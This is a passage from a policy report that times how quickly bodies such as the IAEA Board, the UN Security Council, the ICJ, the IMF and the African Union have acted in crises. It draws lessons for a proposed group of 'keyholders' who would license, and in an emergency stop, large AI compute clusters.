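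Member states have not settled how the two texts fit together. In 1993 the Board cited both when it found North Korea in non-compliance, and took them to require a report to the Security Council. In 2005 it cited Article XII.C in its finding against Iran but put off the report. States also have not agreed on what counts as non-compliance. The IAEA's glossary defines it as a violation of a safeguards agreement, a definition Findlay calls circular.

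The Director-General also gained discretion over the wording of his reports. In 2003 the United States pressed ElBaradei to use the word "non-compliance" in his reports on Iran, hoping this would lead to a referral. His lawyers advised that he could choose whether and when to report and which word to use, and that "breach" meant the same thing, so he wrote "breach". His predecessor, Hans Blix, had used "non-compliance" with little dispute, because in his cases the Board generally accepted that the state had broken its agreement.

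Delegates in Vienna take pride in deciding by consensus and vote only when they can't reach one, which gives states friendly to the accused time to ask for another round of talks. Once they do vote, abstaining does not block a decision, so a member that wants to prevent a finding has to vote against it. The Board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011, with 17 of its 35 members in favor, six against and 11 abstaining. If the 11 had joined the six, the vote would have been tied at 17 and the resolution would have failed.

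### The cases since 1991

The table gives votes in the order for, against, abstaining. Some members were absent or did not vote.

| Case | First warning | Non-compliance finding | Referral | First warning to referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | April 1991, the Security Council cites governments' reports of a weapons programme | 18 July 1991 (31–1–3) | Same resolution | About 15 weeks |
| Romania | Late April 1992, a new government finds undeclared plutonium | 17 June 1992 (no vote) | Same decision, for information | About 7 weeks |
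| North Korea | June 1992, the first inspection ends | 1 April 1993 (28–2–4) | Same resolution | About 10 months |
| Iran, first case | 14 August 2002, an opposition group names secret sites | 24 September 2005 (22–1–12) | 4 February 2006 (27–3–5) | About 3½ years |
| Libya | 19 December 2003, the government admits its programme | March 2004 (no vote) | Same resolution, for information | About 12 weeks |
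| Syria | April 2008, the United States shares intelligence | 9 June 2011 (17–6–11) | Same resolution | Just over 3 years |
| Iran, latest case | 2018, the IAEA investigates undeclared sites | 12 June 2025 (19–3–11) | 9 September 2026 (23–3–8) | About 8 years |

Where accounts differ by a few days, the table uses the dates on the Board's own resolutions. Some accounts date the finding against Iraq to 15 July 1991, for example, but the resolution is dated 18 July. The dates of the first warnings are less exact. Governments had been telling the IAEA about possible secret work in Iran since the early 1990s. The United States had concluded by 2007 that Syria was building a reactor, but told the IAEA only in April 2008, seven months after Israel had bombed it. The table excludes those seven months because it counts from when the IAEA received a warning. According to Findlay, North Korea is the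 only major case up to 2015 that the IAEA detected by itself.

The quickest cases were those in which the government wanted the violation exposed. Romania's post-communist leaders invited inspectors to confirm that the old regime had secretly separated 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, and ElBaradei thought they wanted to discredit the former president. Libya gave up its programme by agreement with the United States and Britain. The Board still found both states in non-compliance but reported them to the Council only for information. This was a reward for Libya, and other governments hoped Iran would notice.

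The Board made no finding of non-compliance against South Korea or Egypt. South Korea admitted in August 2004 that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000, and inspectors learned that other scientists had studied plutonium separation in the early 1980s. The Board called the failure to report this work a serious concern, but noted that the quantities were not significant and passed no resolution. It treated Egypt's undeclared material the same way in early 2005. Pierre Goldschmidt, then head of safeguards, thought both decisions set an "unfortunate precedent", partly because South Korea had refused to let the IAEA visit the laser laboratory involved in 2002 and 2003.

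Romania's breach was just as small, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. South Korea was an American ally and lobbied hard in Washington to avoid comparison with North Korea and Iran. But it had also cooperated with the inspectors and taken corrective action, which gave a Board that wanted to encourage confessions a reason to be lenient.

Support for findings fell from 31 votes in 1991 to 28, 22 and then 17 in 2011. Findlay took this as strong evidence that the Board was becoming more politicised. The decline has not continued, as the latest finding against Iran got 19 votes. In both Iranian cases the referral won more votes than the finding, by 27 to 22 and 23 to 19. The delay between the two votes may have helped the sponsors win over doubtful members, but the Board's membership changes every year, so the voters were not all the same.

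### North Korea: 38 days after ten months

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have concluded a safeguards agreement within 18 months. It took more than six years, so the IAEA was already suspicious when the agreement came into force in April 1992. The government submitted its first declaration on 4 May, ahead of schedule, and inspectors arrived on 25 May. The IAEA analysed the declared plutonium and found that its age did not fit the declaration, which meant North Korea had extracted plutonium at least once without declaring it.

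Blix spent the following months trying to persuade North Korea to cooperate. In Vienna he discussed the problem with the country's nuclear minister. He telephoned his chief inspector at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex, and told him to ask the North Koreans to declare suspected waste stores and open them to inspection. In December he requested "visits" to two of these sites, because the word sounded milder than "inspections". One charitable explanation for North Korea's behaviour was that the country was isolated and did not understand the rules.

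In February 1993 North Korea refused a formal request from Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, for a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine visits. Blix took the matter to a closed Board meeting on 22 February, where members saw American satellite pictures of a trench running from a laboratory to an underground waste tank. The Board had never before been shown a member state's intelligence. The North Korean ambassador said the pictures were fakes. Brazil, China, India and Russia opposed ordering an inspection, but three days later the Board unanimously declared access to the sites "essential and urgent", the test in Article 18 of the safeguards agreement for demanding immediate action.

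North Korea announced on 12 March that it was leaving the NPT. Blix submitted a written report on 31 March, and the next day the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Council. Only China and Libya voted against.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Start of the first inspection (25 May 1992) to the Board's closed meeting (22 February 1993) | 273 |
| Closed meeting to the Board's demand for access (25 February) | 3 |
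| Demand to non-compliance finding and referral (1 April) | 35 |

The Board therefore took 38 days, and almost nine-tenths of the total time had passed before that meeting. Blix had kept its members informed of the dispute since June 1992 but had not yet asked them to do anything decisive.

Several things helped the board move quickly after that. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, says members generally accepted that North Korea had broken its agreement. The pictures gave them specific evidence to judge, and North Korea's announcement that it would leave the treaty weakened the case for waiting longer. China opposed the finding, but its vote on the board counted no more than any other member's.

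### Iran: 454 days after the finding

The latest Iranian case concerns uranium traces that inspectors found at places where Iran had declared no nuclear activity. The IAEA had been investigating since 2018, and Iran's explanations did not satisfy it, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. The resolution did not refer the case to the Security Council, so the Board would have to vote again to do that.

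Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran had no time to respond to the finding, and inspectors lost access to the most important sites. The IAEA estimated that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA thinks that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, but nobody outside Iran has been able to check. The original question was about old traces, but locating the stockpile was now much more urgent.

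The Board put off a referral three times, in September and November 2025 and in March 2026, according to an opinion article in ABP Live. A second war had begun on 28 February, before the third delay. In June 2026 the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it, but again made no referral. Britain, France, Germany and the United States then proposed a referral, which the Board passed on 9 September by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

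In 2005–06 the Board had taken 133 days over the same step, from finding Iran in non-compliance to referring it to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany at first wanted a single resolution to do both. China and Russia objected, so the Europeans dropped the referral, and the finding passed on 24 September 2005. In November Russia offered to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil, and the Board held off. Iran rejected the offer and in January began removing IAEA seals from its centrifuge equipment. The Board referred Iran at a special session on 4 February, without waiting for the regular meeting in March.

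The 454 days are harder to explain. The Board could have acted sooner, because it had a regular meeting every few months and could have called a special one. Iran's supporters probably could not have blocked a referral. Even if all 11 abstainers had sided with the three opponents in June 2025, they would have lost 19 to 14. The Western governments could have had a referral much earlier if they had pressed for it, unless several supporters of the finding would not have backed one. They had less need of it after September 2025, when UN sanctions on Iran returned through a separate procedure that Iran regards as unlawful. Two wars also gave cautious governments a reason not to add to the pressure.

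### What the Security Council did

Iraq was an unusual case because the Council acted before the IAEA did. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Council ordered the country to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and gave inspectors far wider powers than they have under an ordinary safeguards agreement. The Board's finding in July added little to what the Council already knew.

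| Referral | The Council's response |
|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Disarmament order already in force; a plan for long-term monitoring followed in October |
| Romania, June 1992 | The Board asked for no action |
| North Korea, April 1993 | A statement after 7 days and a mild resolution after 40; no sanctions until October 2006 |
| Libya, March 2004 | A statement in April welcoming Libya's cooperation |
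| Iran, February 2006 | A statement after 53 days, a demand to stop enrichment after 177, and sanctions in December |
| Syria, June 2011 | No action by 2015 |
| Iran, September 2026 | Russia and China, which opposed the referral, can veto any sanctions |

North Korea's case shows that a fast finding can achieve little. The Council's resolution of 11 May 1993 only called on North Korea to comply, because China opposed anything stronger. In June 1994, after North Korea had removed large amounts of fuel from its reactor, the Board reported it again and suspended most of the IAEA's technical assistance to it. North Korea left the Agency three days later. An agreement with the United States that year froze its main plutonium facilities, but the agreement collapsed after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The Board reported North Korea again in February 2003,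 and the Council still could not agree on what to do. It imposed its first sanctions on 14 October 2006, more than 13 years after the first referral but only five days after North Korea announced its first nuclear test.

The Council was quicker with Iran in 2006. It first demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and when Iran refused, it restricted sensitive nuclear trade and froze assets. NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* describes three further rounds of sanctions by 2010, along with separate American sanctions that did wider damage to Iran's trade. NIAC is an Iranian-American advocacy group that favours diplomacy, but the order of events is well documented. Iran kept enriching, and accepted comprehensive limits only in July 2015, more than nine years after the referral. The sanctions may have helped persuade Iran to accept them, though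 two years of direct negotiation also came first.

The referral also led Iran to limit inspectors' access. Since late 2003 it had voluntarily applied an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but on the day of the 2006 vote it announced that it would stop. Ordinary inspections continued, and Iran became one of the most heavily inspected countries in the world, but the IAEA lost some of the access that had produced new information about undeclared work.

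Syria's referral produced nothing. Russia argued that the bombed reactor no longer existed and so could not threaten international peace, and by then Syria was sliding into civil war. Iran's 2026 referral may fare no better. On the day of the vote, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, called it "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the UN in Vienna, Reza Najafi, said his country would cooperate only as far as circumstances and safety allowed.

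### Was waiting a failure?

On one view, the Board gave in to political pressure. The Statute says the Board "shall" report after a finding, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 months it took in 2025–26. Delay also gives a state time to destroy evidence. In 2003 inspectors found that Iran had repainted and retiled rooms at a workshop in Tehran just before they arrived. Syria cleared away the ruins of its reactor and put up a new building before letting anyone in. Heinonen complained that postponing reports to the Board let guilty states clean up before the next inspection. John Bolton, then the senior American arms control official, wanted Iran referred to the Council as early as June 2003, and thought European diplomacy was letting Iran avoid the consequences.

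Findlay, writing 11 years before the latest referral, argued that nobody could make the process "machine-like and automatic". Most cases are ambiguous, and no definition could settle in advance which breaches are careless and which are part of a weapons programme. A state that expects the same punishment whatever it does has little reason to confess as Libya did. Once a case reaches the Security Council, the outcome depends on the five governments with vetoes.

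The first Iranian case gives this view some support. In October 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment while it talked to Britain, France and Germany. That arrangement broke down, and in November 2004 Iran agreed again, on condition that the Europeans would not support a referral. They could make that promise only because a referral was not automatic. In return, inspectors had wider access for more than two years, and Iran kept its enrichment work suspended for part of that time. The benefit was temporary, because the second agreement also collapsed and Iran used the time to learn how much resistance it would meet.

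Waiting seems to have gained much less in 2025–26. Fifteen months after the finding, inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites, the stockpile was unaccounted for and a second war had broken out. If the Western governments were leaving room for diplomacy, that diplomacy did not produce access. But a prompt referral probably would not have either, because Russia and China could have vetoed sanctions in the summer of 2025 as easily as in September 2026. The 454-day delay is better evidence that the sponsors saw little use in a referral than that waiting did harm. The harm is likely to come later, if other governments conclude that a finding need not have consequences.

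Another drawback of automatic reporting is that governments put pressure on the person describing the facts instead of on the Board's vote, as the 2003 dispute showed. When American officials tried to make a referral follow from one word, the Director-General stopped using it. WHO's 2009 pandemic announcement similarly drew suspicion because it triggered vaccine contracts. An official whose technical judgement triggers a penalty will hesitate to give it, and interested parties will lobby for a different one.

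Separating the finding from the referral reduces this pressure. In September 2005 the Europeans got a finding through the Board by removing the referral from the draft. If they had insisted on both, China and Russia would have opposed the resolution, and some of the 22 supporters might have abstained. Iran would have gone longer without a formal judgement against it.

The weakness in the IAEA's rules is that they set no date for the Board to return to the question. The safeguards agreements give a state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board, and the Statute gives it "a reasonable time" to put things right, but neither sets a number of days. The Board can therefore wait without voting to do so or explaining why. It could fix a date in the finding, such as its next regular meeting, and vote then on whether to refer the case. In the latest Iranian case, that vote would have fallen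 in September 2025, about three months after the finding, and any government that preferred to wait would have had to say so.

Keyholders deciding about AI compute could copy the IAEA's separation between a technical staff that reports what a cluster is doing and a board that decides how to respond, but they would have to decide much faster. The Board took 38 days in the North Korea case even after it had seen the satellite pictures, whereas a decision to stop chips in use for a seizure of power has to come within 12 hours of the first warning. An accused operator would still deserve a chance to explain, but the rules would have to limit it to a fixed number of hours.

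## Decisions taken within hours or days, and what made them fast

Some groups of states have decided much faster than the IAEA's Board did over North Korea. The UN Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it began, and the African Union suspended Gabon the day after a coup. These cases are memorable but not typical, and studies that timed many responses give a better idea of how long international bodies usually take.

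### How long regional organisations take

Few studies compare how quickly international organisations respond to crises. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024) says that researchers lack good tools for doing so, and proposes timing how long an organisation takes to recognise a crisis, decide on measures and carry them out. The method also considers how precise and binding each decision is, which matters because a vague appeal issued in a day may achieve less than a binding order issued in a week.

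Hardt (2013), in *Keep Friends Close, but Colleagues Closer*, measured how long four regional organisations took to launch all 70 peace operations they set up between 1991 and 2009, excluding fact-finding missions. She counted from when the Security Council passed a resolution calling for an operation, or the host country asked for one, until the operation began on the ground. She also asked ambassadors how often they talked to each other outside formal meetings.

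| Organisation | Average response time | Ambassadors' informal contacts per week | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union (AU) | 3.84 months | 6.60 | 2 a month |
| Organization of American States (OAS) | 4.28 months | 6.20 | 2 a month |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | 4.49 months | 6.22 | 1 a week |
| European Union (EU) | 6.17 months | 5.38 | At least 2 a week |

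The EU had more money than the others and took the longest. Hardt attributes much of the difference to personal ties. Of the 50 ambassadors she interviewed, about 91% said their friendships with other ambassadors mattered to their decisions, and 85% said their most important negotiations took place informally. In a crisis, they phoned a trusted colleague before their own capital about half the time. Friends told each other how far their governments would really go, which saved rounds of formal bargaining. EU ambassadors spent so much time together in formal meetings that they preferred to spend their evenings with other people. Two ambassadors from the EU's largest states disliked each other and rarely met, and their staff complained that this slowed work between the delegations.

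Her book *Time to React* continues the study and credits fast responses to organisations' informal norms as well as their members' friendships. The evidence for either is suggestive at best. It compares only four organisations, and their ambassadors' informal contacts differ by little more than one a week. A gap as large as the EU's would arise by chance about eight times in a hundred, more often than researchers usually accept. The response times also include finding people and equipment, so the EU may have agreed quickly but recruited slowly. Interviews in 2009 can't show how well ambassadors knew each other in the 1990s.

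One of Hardt's examples does show the speed of the decision alone. In March 2008 Colombian troops raided a rebel base in Ecuador, and within four days all the members of the OAS, including both countries, had agreed to send a commission to investigate. Hardt credits trust among the ambassadors, but both governments had also said at the first emergency meeting that they wanted a diplomatic solution.

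She recommends fewer compulsory meetings, so that ambassadors have time to get to know each other. Routine calls among keyholders every six hours could take up that time. Duty officers could handle most of the calls, so that the people who would decide in an emergency have time to meet privately. But private trust works partly by loosening governments' control over their ambassadors, and a government that had not agreed to stop a cluster might disown its keyholder's signature the next morning.

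### What keeps a conflict off the Security Council's agenda

The Security Council can take formal action on a conflict only after putting it on its agenda, which takes nine votes and cannot be vetoed. *Civil Conflict and Agenda-Setting Speed in the United Nations Security Council* (Binder and Golub, 2020) followed 276 episodes of civil conflict between 1990 and the start of 2017. Just under 30% reached the agenda, and the average wait was just over three years. The Council met on Libya in 2011 six days after the uprising turned into armed conflict, but took more than ten years to put Uganda's civil war on its agenda.

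Binder and Golub estimated how various conditions changed the chance that a waiting conflict would reach the agenda on any given day. The chance was 63% lower if one permanent member was allied with the country at war, though only after the first 190 days. It was about 70% lower from the start if more than one was allied with that country, and 80% lower if the country bordered a permanent member. About 200 more civilian deaths raised the chance by some 67%.

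The permanent members' interests therefore slowed the Council even where they had no veto. When nine votes are enough to decide, a powerful state can still persuade others to stay silent. When four or more of the ten elected members were allied with the country at war, the chance of the war reaching the agenda roughly tripled, which suggests that these allies wanted the UN to share the burden. When the elected members' general political views differed widely, the chance fell by about 35%.

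By contrast, *Selective attention*, which covers 1989 to 2019, found that conflicts were more likely to enter the agenda when members had divergent interests in them. The two results may be compatible, because Binder and Golub measured how far members' votes in the General Assembly differed on all subjects. Members may want to argue in public about a war that divides them, but may find it harder to agree on any meeting if they disagree about everything. Neither study timed what happened after a conflict entered the agenda, which is when the veto applies.

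Competition can make governments decide faster. Fuchs and Siewers, in *Speed of Aid*, examined daily decisions on humanitarian aid by 43 donor countries after 516 sudden natural disasters between 2000 and 2022. Donors followed each other's commitments, and reacted faster when the other donor competed with them for the same export and import markets. Keyholders might behave similarly when a rich host country asks for a licence, although the study covers governments deciding alone, not an international body. If one keyholder signs quickly to win favour, the others may hurry to do the same, but they would have no comparable reason to hurry a refusal.

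### The Security Council on Kuwait, Ukraine and COVID-19

Iraqi troops entered Kuwait at about 2 a.m. on 2 August 1990, which was the evening of 1 August in New York. The UN Security Council met there before dawn and voted roughly half a day after the invasion began. *Security Council resolution 660* (1990) passed with 14 votes in favour and none against. The Soviet Union, long one of Iraq's main arms suppliers, voted for it, as did Cuba. Yemen did not take part in the vote.

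The UN Security Council didn't have to investigate, because an army had visibly crossed a border. The resolution also required little of the members who voted for it. It condemned the invasion, demanded an immediate withdrawal, called for negotiations and said the Council would meet again as necessary. Later resolutions required more of members and took longer to adopt.

| Resolution | Days after the invasion | Votes (for, against, abstaining) | What it did |
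|---|---|---|---|
| 660 | 0 | 14–0–0 | Demanded withdrawal |
| 661 | 4 | 13–0–2 | Imposed economic sanctions |
| 665 | 23 | 13–0–2 | Authorised a naval blockade |
| 678 | 119 | 12–2–1 | Authorised force if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991 |

Governments let some of that time pass to see whether sanctions would work. Iraq ignored the first resolution and held Kuwait until a military coalition drove it out in late February 1991, almost seven months after the vote.

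The Council met at least as quickly over Ukraine as over Kuwait. It was in session on the evening of 23 February 2022, New York time, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion. Two days later 11 members voted for a resolution deploring the attack, but Russia vetoed it. The members then used a procedural vote, which Russia could not veto, to call an emergency session of the General Assembly. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to five to demand that Russia withdraw, but it cannot compel a state to do so. Although the Council met quickly both times, it could act against the invader only in Kuwait's case, because all five permanent members agreed.

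A permanent member can also delay a decision whose purpose it supports. On 23 March 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appealed for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries could fight COVID-19. France and Tunisia drafted a resolution to back him. China wanted the text to mention WHO, but the United States, which had accused WHO of favouring China and suspended funding for it, refused. In early May the United States also rejected a compromise that mentioned the UN's "specialized health agencies" without naming WHO.

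The Council unanimously adopted resolution 2532, which did not mention WHO, on 1 July, 100 days after the appeal. By then some of the armed groups that had answered Guterres had gone back to fighting. Colombia's National Liberation Army, for example, had declared a ceasefire for April and let it lapse. Nobody had objected to the ceasefire itself, but a dispute over a phrase about WHO had delayed the resolution.

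### A court order in less than a day

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can also act overnight. In 1982 two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, killed a bank manager during a robbery in Arizona. The authorities did not tell them they had a right to contact their consulate, although a treaty that Germany and the United States had both joined required this. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999 and planned to execute Walter on 3 March.

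Germany applied to the Court at 7.30 p.m. on 2 March, The Hague time. The judges issued their order the next evening, less than 24 hours later and a few hours before the scheduled execution. They told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep Walter LaGrand alive until the Court had decided the case. The US government passed the order to Arizona's governor, who refused a reprieve, and the US Supreme Court declined to intervene. Arizona executed him later that day.

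The judges were quick partly because they had handled a very similar case before. In April 1998 Paraguay brought a case about one of its nationals on death row in Virginia, and the Court held a hearing and issued an order within six days of the application. In LaGrand it skipped the hearing, under a rule that lets it act on its own initiative. Stephen Schwebel, the Court's American president, voted for the order but had serious reservations about deciding without hearing the other side.

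On 15 January, 46 days before Germany applied, Arizona's supreme court had set the execution dates. German diplomats sought clemency in the meantime, and Germany said it had learned only in late February that Arizona officials had known for years that the brothers were German. If Germany had applied in January, the Court could have held a hearing and still ruled weeks before the execution.

The order failed because it depended on the governor of Arizona to carry it out, and American officials argued that such orders did not bind the United States. In June 2001, more than two years after Walter LaGrand's execution, the Court ruled that they do. Keyholders would be more like the governor than the judges, because they could stop the chips themselves by withholding a renewal and would not depend on the operator in the same way.

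### Emergency money for Ukraine

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries running out of foreign currency, approved about $1.4 billion for Ukraine on 9 March 2022, 13 days after the invasion. Its Executive Board did not have to invent terms for a country at war because it used the Rapid Financing Instrument, a type of loan that the IMF had created in 2011 for urgent needs. The loan pays out in a single instalment and does not require a full programme of economic reforms. Ukraine received half of its quota, the financial stake in the IMF that limits how much a country can borrow. The board's 24 members work permanently in Washington, and their votes are weighted by quota. Russia had a seat, but with less than 3% of the votes it could not block the loan.

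A larger loan to the same country took far longer, because the same IMF board had more left to settle and more money at risk if it was wrong. It approved a four-year programme worth $15.6 billion on 31 March 2023, 400 days after the invasion, once the IMF had changed its rules to allow such lending to a country facing exceptional uncertainty.

The IMF acted just as fast during the pandemic. It approved its first emergency COVID-19 loan, to Kyrgyzstan, on 26 March 2020, three days after Guterres's appeal. Dozens of other countries had received such loans by the time the Security Council passed its resolution in July.

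Thirteen days would still be too slow for a keyholder, who would have six hours to consider an urgent request. But the IMF's method could work faster on a smaller question. The keyholders could agree in advance who qualifies for an emergency licence, how much compute it covers and how soon it expires.

### Suspending governments after coups

African organisations have the most experience of judging whether somebody has seized power illegally. The AU's founding treaty of 2000 bars governments that come to power unconstitutionally from taking part in its activities. The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, adopted in 2007, defines such seizures of power to include a coup against an elected government, a leader's refusal to step down after losing an election, and a change to the constitution that prevents democratic change. The AU's Peace and Security Council, which has 15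 members and no vetoes, decides on suspension. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has had its own rule against unconstitutional seizures of power since 2001.

| Country | Takeover | ECOWAS | AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | 20 April 2021 | Not a member | Decided on 14 May not to suspend (24 days) |
| Guinea | 5 September 2021 | Suspended on 8 September (3 days) | Suspended on 10 September (5 days) |
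| Sudan | 25 October 2021 | Not a member | Announced suspension on 27 October (2 days) |
| Niger | 26 July 2023 | Imposed sanctions on 30 July (4 days) | Decided on 14 August to suspend, announced on 22 August (27 days) |
| Gabon | 30 August 2023 | Not a member | Suspended on 31 August (1 day) |

A standing rule saves time because governments settle the penalty before they know which friendly governments it will affect. After a coup, they only have to agree that one has happened. In Gabon, soldiers announced on television that they had taken power, minutes after officials declared President Ali Bongo the winner of a disputed election. Many people in the capital celebrated, but the AU suspended the country.

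The rule does not guarantee speed. When Sudan's army overthrew Omar al-Bashir in April 2019, after months of mass protests, the AU gave the generals 15 days to hand over power and then extended the deadline by up to 60 days. It suspended Sudan only on 6 June, 56 days after the coup, after security forces had killed more than 100 protesters. When the army broke up a civilian-led transition in 2021 that the AU had helped negotiate, the AU suspended Sudan in two days.

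In Niger the AU first gave the soldiers 15 days to return to barracks. ECOWAS had meanwhile threatened to use force, and when the AU's council met on 14 August its members disagreed about whether to support military intervention. The council announced Niger's suspension eight days later. The members could probably have agreed on suspension much sooner if they had dealt with it separately, as the IAEA's Board did with its finding against Iran in 2005.

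Members can avoid applying a rule, as they did with Chad. President Idriss Déby died in April 2021, reportedly of wounds from fighting rebels. The constitution named the president of the National Assembly as his interim successor, but a military council took power under Déby's son Mahamat. The AU sent a fact-finding mission and then decided not to suspend Chad. It asked instead for elections within 18 months and for the members of the military council not to stand. Mahamat Déby stayed in power and won a presidential election in May 2024.

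The AU's rule on unconstitutional takeovers should have covered Chad, whose soldiers had openly bypassed the constitution. The AU's defenders could say that nobody had overthrown Déby, and that Chad's army was fighting jihadist groups across the region. Chad also had influential allies, and the head of the AU's Commission, Moussa Faki Mahamat, was a former Chadian prime minister. The AU never said that these ties affected its decision.

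Suspension shuts a government out of meetings, and the lost standing may discourage other officers from staging coups, but it does not remove soldiers who have already taken power. None of the leaders overthrown in Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon returned to power permanently, though Sudan's army briefly reinstated the prime minister. In Gabon, the general who led the coup won the presidency in April 2025, and the AU lifted the suspension the same month, although its charter bars coup leaders from standing in the elections that follow.

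None of these suspensions would have met the keyholders' 12-hour limit, and even the one in Gabon came after the soldiers had won. A keyholder would also have to watch sitting leaders, and the African rules have worked less well against them. In 2020 Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, changed the constitution and won a third term. The AU did not suspend Guinea for that, but did in 2021, when soldiers overthrew him. Soldiers announcing a takeover are easier to recognise than a president who stretches the law, and other presidents may not want to judge him.

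### The wrong culprit for the Madrid bombings

On the morning of 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. The Spanish government blamed ETA, an armed Basque separatist group that had been killing people in Spain for decades. Spain held an elected seat on the Security Council and asked it to name ETA as the perpetrator. The Council did so unanimously the same day in resolution 1530, although some delegations reportedly had doubts.

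Spanish police had already found a van containing detonators and a recording of Koranic verses. They arrested the first suspects two days later, and the courts eventually convicted members of an Islamist cell. The Council has never corrected its resolution. Spain held a general election three days after the attack, and the governing party had a strong interest in who was blamed, because it had taken a hard line on ETA and supported the unpopular war in Iraq. The government may also have believed what it said that morning, since ETA was the obvious suspect.

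The Council's only source was a government with something to gain. The Council also went further than it needed to, since it could have condemned the bombings, offered Spain help and called on states to find the culprits without naming anybody. The members had named Iraq on the day it invaded Kuwait, but they could all see its army there.

The mistake did little harm, because no state had to take any new action against ETA. A keyholder that made the same mistake would shut down an innocent operator's chips. Rules could require evidence from at least two independent sources, one of them outside the government asking for the stop, before a keyholder identifies a cluster. To suspend a licence, keyholders need to know which chips are causing the danger, but not who planned it or why, so their decision should leave blame to a slower investigation.

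*Time frames* (Eijking, 2026) argues that expertise produced to meet a demand for timely knowledge differs in substance from other expertise. A keyholder's technical staff would work under time pressure every time, and a first report written within six hours is likely to contain guesses. The staff should mark its guesses, and the keyholders should review a stop as soon as better evidence arrives, much as WHO corrected its Ebola declaration in May 2026. The Security Council had no procedure that would have brought resolution 1530 back for review, so a member would have had to embarrass Spain to get it corrected.

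### Which causes of speed a designer can create

| Cause of speed | Example | Time taken | Can a designer create it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among powerful members | Resolution 660 on Kuwait | About half a day | No, but voting rules can reduce the need for it |
| A standing rule | AU suspension of Gabon | 1 day | Yes, for events that outsiders can easily recognise |
| Judges or staff with power to act | LaGrand order | Less than 24 hours | Yes |
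| Money and terms settled in advance | IMF loan to Ukraine | 13 days | Yes, by approving users in advance |
| Trust among delegates | OAS commission on Colombia and Ecuador | 4 days | Only partly |

Several of these causes usually work together. The IMF had money and terms ready, a board in permanent session, and no member with a veto. The International Court of Justice had judges who could act without asking governments, and a similar case to copy. One cause alone may therefore speed up a decision less than these examples suggest.

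Staff tend to be given or to take on more decisions in emergencies, whether or not anybody plans it. Olsson and Verbeek (2016), in *International organisations and crisis management*, studied three crises, including SARS, and found that international organisations gained more autonomy when time pressure was higher. Three cases cannot establish a general rule, but WHO's improvised travel warnings in 2003 fit the pattern. If a body's designers give staff no emergency powers, staff may take some anyway, without limits or review.

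In Petrie's design, the holders of a compute key could not sign emergency licences in advance, because each licence has to respond to a new random number from the chip. But they could approve hospitals, power companies and public health agencies beforehand, record which chips each one uses and rehearse the signing. When a request came, they would only have to confirm that it was genuine and sign the licence.

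A standing rule for seizures of power would need triggers that keyholders can check from outside, such as soldiers announcing on national television that they have taken control, or a government suspending parliament. The Chadian case is a reason to write the rule so that a listed event stops renewals for the country's large clusters unless the keyholders vote to continue them. The state's friends would then have to defend an exception in public within hours. The rule would be dangerous if somebody could fake a trigger. It would also be dangerous if the clusters ran hospitals, so such users would need their own licences.

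Whether powerful states agree explains the Security Council's best and worst performances, and no procedure can make them agree. A body can adopt a voting rule that doesn't require unanimity, as the IMF and the AU have, but Binder and Golub's results suggest that powerful members will still slow decisions by lobbying the others. Powerful members can also refuse to take part. Russia stayed in the IMF after losing the argument over the IMF's loan to Ukraine, but the loan had cost Russia little. A state that expected other governments to outvote it over chips on its own territory might never allow locks to be installed on them.

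## Choosing what happens when no decision is taken

Any rule that sets a deadline must also specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. Whoever prefers that default gains from delay, because they only have to prevent a decision. The IAEA's Board could leave Iran's case unreferred for 454 days because the default was to do nothing. If the rules had sent the case to the Security Council unless the Board voted otherwise, Iran's supporters would have needed a majority to block the referral, and in June 2025 they had three votes.

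### Counting the blocking group

A blocking group is the smallest number of members who can prevent a decision by withholding support. If a body has N members and a decision needs q votes in favour, the blocking group is N − q + 1 members. For example, if 30 of 51 members must agree, 22 can prevent a decision, since only 29 remain. Members who abstain, stay away or wait for instructions all help to block the decision, whatever their reasons.

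The formula doesn't work for bodies that count only the votes cast, such as the IAEA's Board, because the size of the blocking group depends on how many members abstain. Where a member has a veto, that member can block a decision alone.

When a body with an odd number of members decides by simple majority, the default makes no difference if every member takes a side. Four members out of seven will win whether the vote is on starting something or stopping it. The default matters when members are absent or undecided, as they often are in an emergency, or when the rules require more than a simple majority.

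### Two treaties on inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. Under *Article IX*, the treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members, or 31, find within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The Council therefore cannot stop an inspection if 11 members do nothing. Its deliberations may not delay the inspectors.

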